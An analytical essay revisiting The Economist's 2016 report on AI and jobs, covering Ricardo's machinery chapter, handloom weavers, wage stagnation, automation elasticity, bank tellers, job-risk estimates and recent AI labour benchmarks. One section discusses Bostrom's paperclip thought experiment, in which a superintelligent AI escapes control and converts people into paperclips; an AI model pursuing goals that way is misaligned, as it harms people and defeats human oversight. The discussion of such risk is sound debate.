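# The Economist's 2016 special report on artificial intelligence, jobs and the "machinery question"

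## What The Economist published in June 2016

"The return of the machinery question" is a special report, or set of linked articles, on artificial intelligence (AI) by Tom Standage in the June 25th 2016 issue of The Economist. Standage opened by asking whether AI would cause mass unemployment or even destroy mankind, and he thought history could offer some clues. The "machinery question" was the British debate, from about 1820, over whether machines harm the working class. The economist David Ricardo took it up in 1821.

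One article explained the technology. Others covered jobs, education and welfare, and "Frankenstein's paperclips" covered the danger of AI escaping human control. The same issue carried an editorial, "March of the machines", which gave the magazine's own view. *Artificial intelligence. March of the machines* (García Veiga, 2016) summarised that view for readers at Mexico's national university. According to this summary, the fears of 2016 echoed those of the steam age, and the move to new kinds of work could again be painful, but it would go faster this time because new technologies spread more quickly.

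In a blog post on the report, the technology commentator Irving Wladawsky-Berger cited John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1930 of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. A machine can do away with most of the work in a trade and cause no lasting unemployment if other work turns up quickly enough, while a modest machine can cause plenty if nothing turns up. Knowing what machines can do is therefore not enough to tell whether they will cause mass unemployment.

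It also matters whether one counts tasks or jobs. A task is a single activity, and a job is a bundle of them. An accounts clerk, for example, checks invoices, chases late payers and explains to a shopkeeper why the books don't balance. If software takes over checking invoices, the clerk may still have a job, though perhaps a different one. Wladawsky-Berger gave the usual rule of thumb that routine tasks that follow rules are automated first. The economist Daniel Susskind (2018) argued that economists who relied on this kind of rule had severely underestimated machines, which could already do many tasks once thought out of reach.

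### Why the question came back

For years many researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" because it promised more than they could deliver. The ImageNet Challenge, a contest between computer programs to label photographs correctly, brought the phrase back into use. Aguilar (2016), in *Technology. From not working to neural networking*, gave the scores from Standage's article: the winning program was right 72% of the time in 2010, 85% in 2012 and 96% in 2015, compared with about 95% for people. Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto won in 2012 using deep learning, which means training many-layered neural networks on data instead of writing rules by hand.

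A neural network is a large collection of simple arithmetic units in layers. Take one that has to tell cats from dogs:

1. The input layer receives a picture as a list of numbers, which give the brightness and colour of each dot.
2. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by "weights", adds up the results and passes a number on. There may be many of these hidden layers, which is what makes a network "deep".
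3. The output layer produces two scores, one for "cat" and one for "dog". At first the weights are random, so the scores are worthless.
4. People have already labelled the training pictures. Suppose the picture is a cat, so that the score for "cat" ought to be 1, and the network gives 0.3. The training program measures the error and works back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it.
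5. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and *η* is a small step size.

The program repeats this over many pictures, until the network can label pictures that were not in the training set. Nobody writes down what a cat looks like. This undermined the old rule of thumb about routine work. People easily recognise a face or a spoken word but cannot say how they do it, so programmers had no rules to write until deep learning let them use examples instead.

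Networks could also be trained without labelled examples, through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, occasionally receives a reward, and adjusts the network to get more reward. Games suit this method well. In March 2016, three months before the special report, DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined two deep networks with other components, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.

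Most of the technology's everyday uses were less dramatic. *Artificial intelligence. The return of the machinery question* (Aguilar, 2016) listed search engines, spam filters, web-page translation, voice commands, card-fraud detection and self-driving cars. Image tagging was another use. Each system did one kind of task. Some researchers, including DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, hoped for an "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) that could handle a wide range of tasks, but nobody had a product in 2016.

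Aguilar reported that, according to the data-analysis firm Quid, buyers and investors spent a record $8.5 billion on AI companies in 2015, almost four times as much as in 2010. Google, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft were adding AI to their online services and hiring researchers from universities. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University had estimated in 2013 that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, and the bank Merrill Lynch thought AI might cut employment costs by $9 trillion by 2025. The bank's figure now seems too high, given what AI agents could do in 2025.

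### What the systems do ten years later

The chatbots and agents of 2026 still run on neural networks, and training still means adjusting weights to reduce an error, but the training examples are different. Wright (2026) explains that a large language model starts without anything like a dictionary and slowly gets better at predicting the next word as it goes through huge amounts of text. The next word in the text is the right answer, so nobody has to label it. Wright quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said of a system's knowledge of language that "it wasn't put in by people". One model trained this way can translate, write software and answer legal questions, whereas engineers in 2016 would have built a separate system for each task.

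The most advanced results now go far beyond image tagging. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's new model solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release in November. The model also rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check, which took 30 hours.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a better guide to employment than physics problems are. It tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including product design, architecture, animation and data analysis. Most came from professionals on the freelance platform Upwork, who sold the researchers the client's brief, the input files and their own finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable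 client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best rate at 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The best rate had risen from one project in forty to two in five over about thirteen months.

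Better models account for only part of the rise, because the testers also gave the agents better equipment for the mid-2026 round. The agents had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent to criticise the first one's work before submission. This seems a fair way to measure what a business could get out of the technology, but it makes the early and later scores less comparable.

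The testers tried to save money by having an AI system judge the projects, but it passed 17.9% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In GPT-5.5's bathroom redesign, for example, the attractive picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model that should have produced it was crude and malformed. Catching this requires opening and inspecting the 3D file, which agents still do unreliably. This evidence suggests that an employer who gives such work to AI would still need someone competent to check it.

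How hard a task is for people turned out to be a poor predictor of how hard it is for machines. In the mid-2026 results, the success rate did not fall as projects got longer. Models still could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", and "jagged" describes these results well.

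A freelance project is more than a task but less than a job. Mazeika and his co-authors left out physical work and projects that required dealing with other people, which take up much of the week in many jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees. So a model can match a professional on two in five freelance projects and still fall short of what an employer expects from staff. But that two-in-five figure rose quickly, so it would be unwise to rely too heavily on the shortfall.

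### "Frankenstein's paperclips"

A separate article covered the other half of Standage's opening question, whether AI might destroy mankind. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, illustrated the danger with a thought experiment about a machine far cleverer than people whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people, because its goal was badly chosen, not out of malice. Bostrom worried that an AI able to improve itself repeatedly might become this clever, a level he called superintelligence, and have goals incompatible with human survival.

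Standage's article played this down. Its subtitle began "Techies do not believe that artificial intelligence will run out of control", and it cited Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, who compared worrying about the dangers of advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone has set foot there (Aguilar, 2016, *Frankenstein’s paperclips*).

Ng's comparison is about timing, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on timing. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made this point later in 2016 in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to another sceptic, Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had asked AI researchers when superintelligence would arrive. Because 67.5% expected it to take more than 25 years, he concluded that few of them saw a threat. Russell had given that answer himself, and he was worried. A distant danger can still need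 decades of preparation. Ng's remark is stronger as a claim about priorities, since effort spent on a remote problem is not available for a near one.

The subtitle was also too sweeping. Dafoe and Russell cited Bostrom's survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". The survey shows that plenty of "techies" were uneasy, but not that most researchers feared for humanity's survival, since "on balance bad" covers many outcomes short of catastrophe. At least one reader who took the danger seriously had not expected The Economist to mention paperclips, and thought the coverage significant even though it was dismissive.

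Most of the worries that Standage treated as pressing were nearer-term. The app FindFace could match a photograph of a stranger to a social-media profile. Investigators had begun using it to identify suspects and witnesses, and an authoritarian government could use the same technique to identify people who had attended a protest years earlier. The best face-recognition program, from Baidu, was right 99.77% of the time, compared with 97.64% for people. The difficulty with self-driving cars was partly that people tolerated drivers' errors far more readily than they would a machine's, even though drivers' errors caused most of the roughly 3,000 road deaths a day. Experts disagreed about military uses of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted a complete ban, while the roboticist Ronald Arkin thought machines might behave better than soldiers, since they would not rape, loot or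 make poor decisions under stress.

Standage's article also covered a proposal to reduce the larger danger by spreading AI widely, so that no single machine or company held too much power. Elon Musk and others had founded OpenAI in December 2015 with more than $1 billion in funding and a promise to publish all its results. Critics replied that AI would be harder to control the more widely it spread.

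Expert opinion has since moved a good way towards Bostrom's view. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, who led the team that won the image contest in 2012; Hassabis, who heads the company behind AlphaGo; and Bengio, who in 2016 had wanted AI kept out of weapons. It is no longer accurate to write that techies do not believe in the risk, though the signatures don't show how likely the signatories think extinction is, or what researchers who did not sign believe.

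One leading company has adopted the kind of remedy the critics favoured. In November 2026 Anthropic released its newest model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. These restrictions address what people might do with the model, a concern closer to Standage's worries about face recognition and weapons than to Bostrom's paperclip scenario.

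## The comparison with the machinery debate of the 1820s

Wladawsky-Berger outlined Standage's historical argument. The fear that machines harm workers has returned several times since the 1820s, and each time technology eventually created more jobs than it destroyed. But the 19th-century transition was traumatic: workers waited decades to see the full benefit in their wages, the move from farms to factory towns contributed to unrest across Europe, and governments took a century to respond with new education and welfare systems. The worrying claims about wages and the first fifty years need separate evidence from the reassuring claim about long-run employment.

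### Ricardo's change of mind

Ricardo had once thought that workers had little to fear from machinery. In 1821 he explained his earlier reasoning in "On Machinery", a new chapter for the third edition of his book *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. If a new machine let the same workers make four times as many stockings, but people wanted only twice as many, the stocking trade would let some workers go. The capital that used to pay them would still exist, however, and its owner would want a profit on it, so he would hire them to make something else. Wages would hold up and stockings would get cheaper.

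He now thought this was wrong, and gave a numerical example to show why. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessaries that support his workers for the year. In an ordinary year they produce necessaries worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000, his 10% profit, and keeps £13,000 for next year's wages. Then one year he sets half his men to building a machine.

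| | Ordinary year | Year of building the machine | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | none | £7,500 | none |
| Capitalist's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

At the end of the building year the capitalist is as rich as before. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools, a machine worth £7,500 and £5,500 in necessaries, a total of £20,000, and he has had his usual profit. But he can now pay only £5,500 in wages, 58% less than before. From then on the smaller workforce, helped by the machine, produces £7,500 a year, which covers its wages and his profit, so only the workers have lost. Ricardo thought his earlier mistake was to assume that a country's net income (profits and rents) and its gross income (everything it produces)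 always rise together. Because capitalists look to net income, they may adopt a machine that reduces the gross income on which employment depends.

Ricardo attached several conditions to this result. If the machine raises output so much that the gross product does not fall, every class gains. Even if the gross product falls at first, cheaper goods make it easier for capitalists to save out of the same profit, and their new savings employ more people. To keep his example simple, he had also assumed that the machine arrives suddenly, whereas real inventions come gradually and mostly absorb new savings instead of money already spent on wages. He did not want the state to discourage machinery, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), Nassau Senior allowed only two cases in which machinery could lower the general rate of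 wages. One was Ricardo's, where workers build machines when they would otherwise have made goods for workers. The other was a machine that consumes more of those goods than it produces.

The example also assumes that employers pay wages out of a stock of goods set aside beforehand, so putting more into machinery leaves less for wages. A modern firm that can borrow to buy its machines does not face quite this choice. The example still supports the more limited point that an investment can be worthwhile for the owner and yet reduce the demand for labour, so higher profits do not prove that workers will benefit.

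### Weavers and Luddites

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think that events in the cotton industry probably changed Ricardo's mind, though nobody has found exactly when. His earlier optimism fitted the first cotton machines well. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 hours by about 1795. Many spinners lost their work, but cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, and handloom weaving was easy to learn and could be done at home. By some accounts, weavers in the 1780s and 1790s earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

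Then weaving came under pressure. In 1806 a handloom weaver earned about 240 old pence (£1) a week, twice as much as a cotton factory worker. By 1820 he earned 99 pence, less than the factory worker, and his real wage had more than halved. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

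For a generation, machinery hurt weavers' pay, but most of them did not lose their jobs. Their number rose from about 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820 and was still about that high in the early 1830s. It later collapsed, to 43,000 by 1850 according to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). Anyone looking only for mass unemployment, as Standage's opening question leads readers to do, would have missed the worst case in the machinery debate.

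The power loom does not fully explain the early part of this fall in wages. In 1820, when wages had already more than halved, Britain had about 14,000 power looms, and factories employed 11,000 weavers, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers. Power looms were hardly faster than handlooms in the first decade of the century, though by the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast. Meanwhile, the handloom trade had more than doubled in size, and almost anyone could enter it. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall, and power looms then prevented wages from recovering. Acemoglu and Johnson mention how easy it was to become a weaver, but they give the power loom more weight than these dates seem to support.

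Weavers who wanted to leave the trade had few places to go, because cotton factories did not expand quickly enough to take many of them until the 1820s. Some also hated the idea of working in a mill, where they would become "hands" and keep hours set by somebody else. The historian E. P. Thompson, on whom Acemoglu and Johnson draw, described weaving as a family trade in which people worked at home, talked and sang at the loom, and ate together at times they chose.

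The Luddites, who broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1816, are now a byword for hostility to technology. According to Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth's *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), the Luddites' aims varied by region. In Nottingham they cared more about low wages and working practices than about machines as such. In Lancashire the machines seem to have been a convenient target in a dispute with employers. Only the wool-croppers of Yorkshire were clearly determined to slow mechanisation. Historians still argue about the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32, in which farm labourers attacked threshing machines. Mokyr and his co-authors think the rioters were as angry about cheap Irish labour as about the machines, while Crafts cites newer research that connects the riots to the spread of the machines, which had eliminated many labourers' winter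 earnings.

### Engels' pause

Weavers were only one group, so their experience cannot show whether British workers in general had to wait decades. The best-known evidence that they did is in Allen's *Engels' pause* (2009), which named the period after Friedrich Engels' 1845 book on the English working class. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

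In Allen's account, the pause in wage growth was part of how industrialisation worked. The new technology made capital more valuable, and profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late 18th century to over 40% in the middle of the 19th, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about half. Owners saved and invested much of their profit, which financed growth. Once they had built up as much capital as the technology required, wages started to rise along with productivity.

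Crafts disputed both of the famous numbers. Allen's own method, correctly applied, gives growth in output per worker of 39%, and his cost-of-living index gives wage growth of 18%. On these figures, output per worker still grew about twice as fast as wages. Other historians have estimated much higher wage growth over the same period. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put it at 35% and Gregory Clark at 46.5%. Clark's figure would mean there was no pause, but neither Allen nor Crafts considers his wage figures an improvement.

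Crafts's more important objection concerns prices. A mill owner compares the wage he pays with the price of cloth, while his worker compares it with the price of bread. Cloth was getting cheaper much faster than most of what workers bought, so a wage that bought little more bread could cost the employer much more in cloth. From 1770 to 1840 output per worker rose by 43.9%. Wages rose by 39.8% measured against the prices of what Britain produced, but by only 27.1% measured against the cost of living. The first wage figure is the right one for working out how employers and workers divided the proceeds, and it implies that labour's share hardly changed. Profits took a larger share, but at the expense of landlords.

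If so, workers waited mainly because there was little to share. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year in the sixty years before 1830, while the population grew about three times as fast as earlier in the 18th century. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and its greatest effect came nearly a century after James Watt's patent.

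Crafts's argument about shares of national income seems stronger than Allen's, since he could use price data that did not exist when Allen wrote. But workers' living standards depended on what their wages would buy, and even on Crafts's figures this rose by just 11.6% in the fifty years to 1820. Standage's statement that decades passed before wages caught up therefore still holds, unless Clark is right. The lesson is weaker than it first appears, though, because early industrial Britain had no technology that quickly raised productivity across the whole economy, so it cannot show how workers would fare with one.

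### The alarms of 1930 and the 1960s

Later scares provide further reassurance. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected living standards in advanced countries to be four to eight times higher within a century. He thought people would then share out the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. Mokyr and colleagues report that annual hours per worker in the rich Western economies fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, which is still nearer thirty hours a week than fifteen. Some of the labour that machines saved therefore became free time, which employment figures do not show.

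The American scare of the 1960s resembles the present one more closely, because it included office work. *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013) describes a 1963 photograph in Life magazine of a machine tool called the Milwaukee-Matic, surrounded by the 18 workers it could replace. The economist Robert Heilbroner thought machines were taking over the "sorting, filing, checking, calculating" skills of the office and would gradually make human labour redundant. He also believed there was a limit to how much people would want to buy. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who expected average family incomes to grow enormously, replied that people would think of ways to spend the money.

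President Lyndon Johnson appointed the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to investigate. The chairman's introduction to its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (February 1966), records that unemployment had by then fallen from 5.4% to about 4%, and credits the tax cuts and other budget measures that began in 1964. Unemployment fell even though the machines remained in use, which is good evidence that weak spending had caused much of it. Mokyr and his co-authors point out that worries about automation have often appeared when growth was flagging, which makes it easy to blame machines for a slump.

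The commission accepted that technology displaced particular workers, and it worried about those with little education. That worry proved better founded than Heilbroner's. Akst cites an estimate that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for men who had not finished high school. These figures include men who had stopped working, some by choice, and foreign trade also contributed to the decline. Even so, they suggest that the scare was not simply a mistake.

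### How much the past can show

Acemoglu and Johnson draw a pessimistic lesson from the British case, which is that wages do not necessarily rise with output per worker, though economists often assume they do. Employers base pay on what one more worker would add to output, and automation can raise output per worker without raising that amount. In an almost fully automatic factory, output per worker is enormous, yet an extra worker adds next to nothing. Workers gain if automation makes another kind of work more valuable, as spinning machines did for weaving, or if technology creates new tasks for people. Such tasks were not a central feature of industrialisation until the railways of the 1830s, and they became widespread only after about 1850.

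They add a political condition, taken from Thompson. Before 1832, fewer than one in ten British men could vote. Workers had no legal right to bargain collectively, while factory owners in the same area informally agreed not to hire workers who had left one another's factories. In their view, workers shared fully in growth only after technology had created new tasks and institutions had given workers more power.

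Mokyr and colleagues draw on many of the same facts but are more optimistic. They find no evidence that machines caused large-scale unemployment. The new industries needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and later workers in trades that no economist of the 1820s had foreseen. A weaver's children could become engineers or telegraph operators. They concede that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up, and they do not deny that the weavers suffered.

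The two accounts therefore differ mainly about why conditions improved. The evidence for the political condition is rather thin. Acemoglu and Johnson report wide agreement that real wages grew steadily from the mid- or late 1830s, but Parliament did not give the vote to large numbers of urban working men until 1867. Allen's model reproduces both the stagnation and the recovery from technology and investment alone. Political power may well have mattered more for things that wage series leave out, such as child labour, safety and the length of the working day. The condition about new tasks is better supported, and Mokyr's group in effect accepts it, since new kinds of work are their main reason for thinking the fears proved wrong.

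AI could break this pattern. Mokyr and his co-authors wrote in 2015 that the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not reason, read or hear. They thought it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different if AI acquired such abilities. Past economies created new work for people partly because machines could not do it. New work may not go to people if a machine can learn a task as soon as somebody thinks of it, and the rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index makes this less hypothetical than it was in 2015.

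The false alarms give good reason to distrust anyone who announces a date for the end of work, but much less reason to think that it could never happen. There have been only a handful, and all concerned machines that left most mental work to people. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, gives a better reason for doubt, which is that much of the economy is physical. To take over completely, AI would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers. This protects some jobs for as long as robots are bad at them, but it offers little protection to office jobs such as accounting.

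Mokyr and his co-authors fall back on comparative advantage, the principle that people can still do useful work even when machines are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft ten contracts or translate 100 letters, and a person can draft one contract or translate two letters. In the time it takes to draft a contract, the machine could translate ten letters, but the person could translate only two. If machine time is scarce, the machine should therefore translate and the person should draft. But nobody will pay the person more for an hour than a tenth of the price of an hour of machine time, because the machine could draft ten contracts in that hour. As machine time gets cheaper, the most that the person can earn falls with it. Comparative advantage implies that people will have work, as the handloom weavers did, but not that the work will pay well.

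Standage's editors expected the transition to be quicker this time. That might shorten a pause in wage growth, but it would also remove the chance to adjust over a generation, which helped in the 19th century. Mokyr and his co-authors call the weavers' decline largely a "one-generation affair", and much of the adjustment came through children who took up other trades. If AI changes an occupation within ten years, the people already in it will have to adapt.

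## The argument that automation creates more jobs than it destroys

Standage's case against mass unemployment drew on the economist James Bessen, who argued that an occupation usually gains work when computers take over part of it. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the special report cited Bessen's finding that between 1982 and 2012 American employment grew significantly faster in occupations that made more use of computers, such as graphic design. Some of this growth occurred because jobs that used computers heavily displaced those that didn't within the same industry. The finding is therefore not enough to show that computers created jobs overall, which would also require an explanation of how automating a task could lead employers to hire more people.

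### From a cheaper task to more jobs

Part of the answer is complementarity, which means that automating one task raises the value of the human tasks that go with it. Autor (2015) explained this in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* with a model named after the O-ring, the cheap rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, a product is worthless if any step in making it goes wrong. Suppose there are ten steps and each goes right 90% of the time. The process then succeeds 35% of the time, and a worker who raises the reliability of the last step to 99% adds about 3.5 percentage points to that rate. If machines first make the other nine steps 99% reliable, the same improvement adds more than eight points.

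The effect on jobs also depends on demand. Suppose a shirt takes ten hours to make, a machine cuts this to five, and competition between shirtmakers then halves the price. If customers buy three times as many shirts, the trade needs 50% more hours of work than before, but if they buy only one and a half times as many, it needs 25% fewer.

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, derived the general condition. Let *A* be output per hour of work and *L* the number of hours, so that output is *A* × *L*. In a competitive market the price is the wage divided by *A*, which means that when *A* doubles, the price halves. How much more people then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, *ε*, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If *ε* stays constant and wages do not change, multiplying output per hour by *A* multiplies sales by *A*^*ε*. Dividing by *A* gives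 the change in employment:

employment is multiplied by *A*^(*ε* − 1)

Jobs grow if the elasticity is above one and shrink if it is below one.

This formula covers a single trade. When a trade shrinks, its customers spend the money they save on something else. Autor's example is the car, which put blacksmiths and stable hands out of work but brought roadside motels and fast food. Farming fell from 41% of the American workforce in 1900 to 2% in 2000, yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century. An average American in 2015 could have matched the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Few people chose to, because they wanted more goods and services than people had in 1915.

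Autor did not think every worker benefits. A labourer who is good with a shovel but can't drive an excavator will probably earn less as excavators spread. Even workers whose skills complement the machine may gain little if many others can do the same work. When American house prices rose, for example, so many people became estate agents that the average agent earned no more than before.

### Weavers after the power loom

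Standage's historical example was American weaving. During the 19th century the amount of coarse cloth a weaver could make in an hour rose 50-fold, and between 1830 and 1900 the number of weavers quadrupled. If their hours didn't change, they made about 200 times as much cloth. Solving 50^(*ε* − 1) = 4 gives an elasticity of about 1.35. In Bessen's figures for cotton textiles, output per hour rose nearly 30-fold and cloth consumption rose 100-fold, which gives almost exactly the same elasticity.

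But this calculation attributes every extra yard of cloth to the lower price. There were about six times as many Americans in 1900 as in 1830, and they would have bought far more cloth even if the price had never changed. Cloth per person rose about 33-fold, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.9. Americans were also richer by 1900, so the response to price alone was probably smaller still. Whatever the exact productivity figure, the elasticity per person must be below one, because the number of weavers grew more slowly than the population. Standage's example therefore shows that a trade can grow while machines transform it, but population growth seems to account for much of the increase in weavers.

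Nor were these the same sort of weavers as Britain's handloom weavers. They tended power looms in factories.

The American textile industry eventually shrank too. Over 300,000 production workers made broadwoven textiles in 1958, and only 16,000 did in 2011. Imports took some of these jobs, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen thinks technology and changing demand explain most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s. He builds on the 19th-century French economist Jules Dupuit's idea that people have many uses for a good and value some more than others. When cloth is expensive, people buy a first set of clothes and little else. As it gets cheaper, they buy more clothes, and later curtains. Once they have enough cloth for nearly everything they want, further price cuts hardly increase sales.

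Bessen fitted this model to two centuries of data on cotton and to shorter series for steel and cars, allowing for changes in income. The table gives his elasticities for the first and last years of each series, and the change in jobs that the formula above implies if output per hour rises by 10%.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Effect on jobs | Late elasticity | Effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
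| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | +11% | 0.02 (1995) | −9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +27% | 0.16 (1982) | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +73% | 0.15 (2007) | −8% |

The same kind of progress that once created jobs in these industries later destroyed them. Faster progress creates jobs faster as long as demand is elastic, but it also satisfies demand sooner. Partly for this reason, Bessen limited his argument about AI to the next 10 or 20 years. He suggested that demand for many financial and health services might still be elastic, and that AI could change this by making them cheap.

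His other reason was that the formula applies only while people still do part of the work. That used to be a safe assumption. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation by 2010. In 2018 Bessen added that AI "fails miserably" at many things people do. The assumption is less safe now that AI agents can complete two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

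### Bank tellers

Standage's more recent example was the cash machine. The United States had about 400,000 of them by 2010, yet the number of bank tellers had risen from 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling credit cards and loans.

Autor's account of the same case is more cautious. Between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers at the average branch fell by over a third, while the number of urban branches rose by over 40%, leaving total teller numbers roughly unchanged. Deregulation had also allowed banks to open more branches, so cash machines were not the only cause of the expansion. And because the labour force was growing, tellers became a smaller share of it.

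The story of bank tellers also ends at a date that suits the argument. *Tellers*, a 2012 occupational profile from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, put the number of teller jobs at 560,000 in 2010 and projected a 1% rise by 2020. The current version of the profile gives 339,200 for 2025, which is 39% fewer than in 2010, and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. The decline may have begun before 2010. A separate Bureau series gives 607,960 tellers in May 2007 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*) and 423,570 in May 2020.

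The bureau blames online banking, which lets customers deposit a cheque by phone and has led banks to close branches. In 2012 it warned that online and mobile banking would reduce demand for tellers, but it badly underestimated the effect. Fortune (2026) quotes the essayist David Oks, who draws a general lesson from the case: "It is paradigm replacement, not task automation, that actually displaces workers." Phones gave customers a reason not to visit a branch at all, whereas cash machines had taken over only one task inside it.

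Oks's distinction fits an assumption in Bessen's model, that a product has no close substitute, or at least none whose price changes much. Online banking was a close substitute for the branch, and it became much cheaper and easier to use. The same could happen with AI. Software may make an accountant more productive, but this helps the accountant only while clients still want one.

### Why one estimate was 47% and another 9%

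Frey and Osborne's 47%, from *The Future of Employment* (2013), is the share of American workers in occupations with a high estimated probability of automation. To produce the estimates, they and a group of machine-learning researchers used job descriptions to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt surest about. An occupation counted as automatable only if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine characteristics in an American government database, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations in their data.

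Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, allowed for differences in what people in the same occupation do. They found that 9% of jobs were automatable on average across 21 countries, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. Paul Wallace, a former European economics editor of The Economist, cites their figure for America, also 9%, in a Reuters column, *Why You Shouldn’t Worry About Robots Stealing Your Jobs* (2016). He gives the example of bookkeeping, which looks highly vulnerable to automation but generally involves dealing with people.

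Suppose that out of 100 bookkeepers, 20 only enter figures and the other 80 also discuss the accounts with clients. If researchers give the whole occupation a single high risk score, all 100 jobs count as at risk. If they look at what each bookkeeper does, only 20 jobs count. This is how two teams can get such different totals even if they agree about what machines can do.

Rating individual jobs seems the better method, but job losses could still exceed 9%. An occupation that keeps some human tasks may employ fewer people, depending on demand. Bank tellers, for example, still do work that no machine has taken over, but there are 39% fewer of them. Neither estimate accounted for how demand would respond, so neither was a forecast of unemployment, although journalists and politicians often treated the 47% figure as one.

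The 47% estimate also looks dated because Frey and Osborne counted originality and a knowledge of fine arts as obstacles to automation. They thought creative work would be safe for decades because nobody could state creative values clearly enough to put them into a program. Deep learning got around that problem, and AI now produces passable illustrations and marketing copy. Robots still struggle with much of the manual work that Frey and Osborne also considered difficult to automate.

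Their horizon of "a decade or two" runs until 2033, so the estimate could still prove right in some form. After thirteen years, though, American employment has not fallen on anything like this scale.

### Employment since ChatGPT

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over.

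Standage's forecast of no mass unemployment has held up so far. Employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

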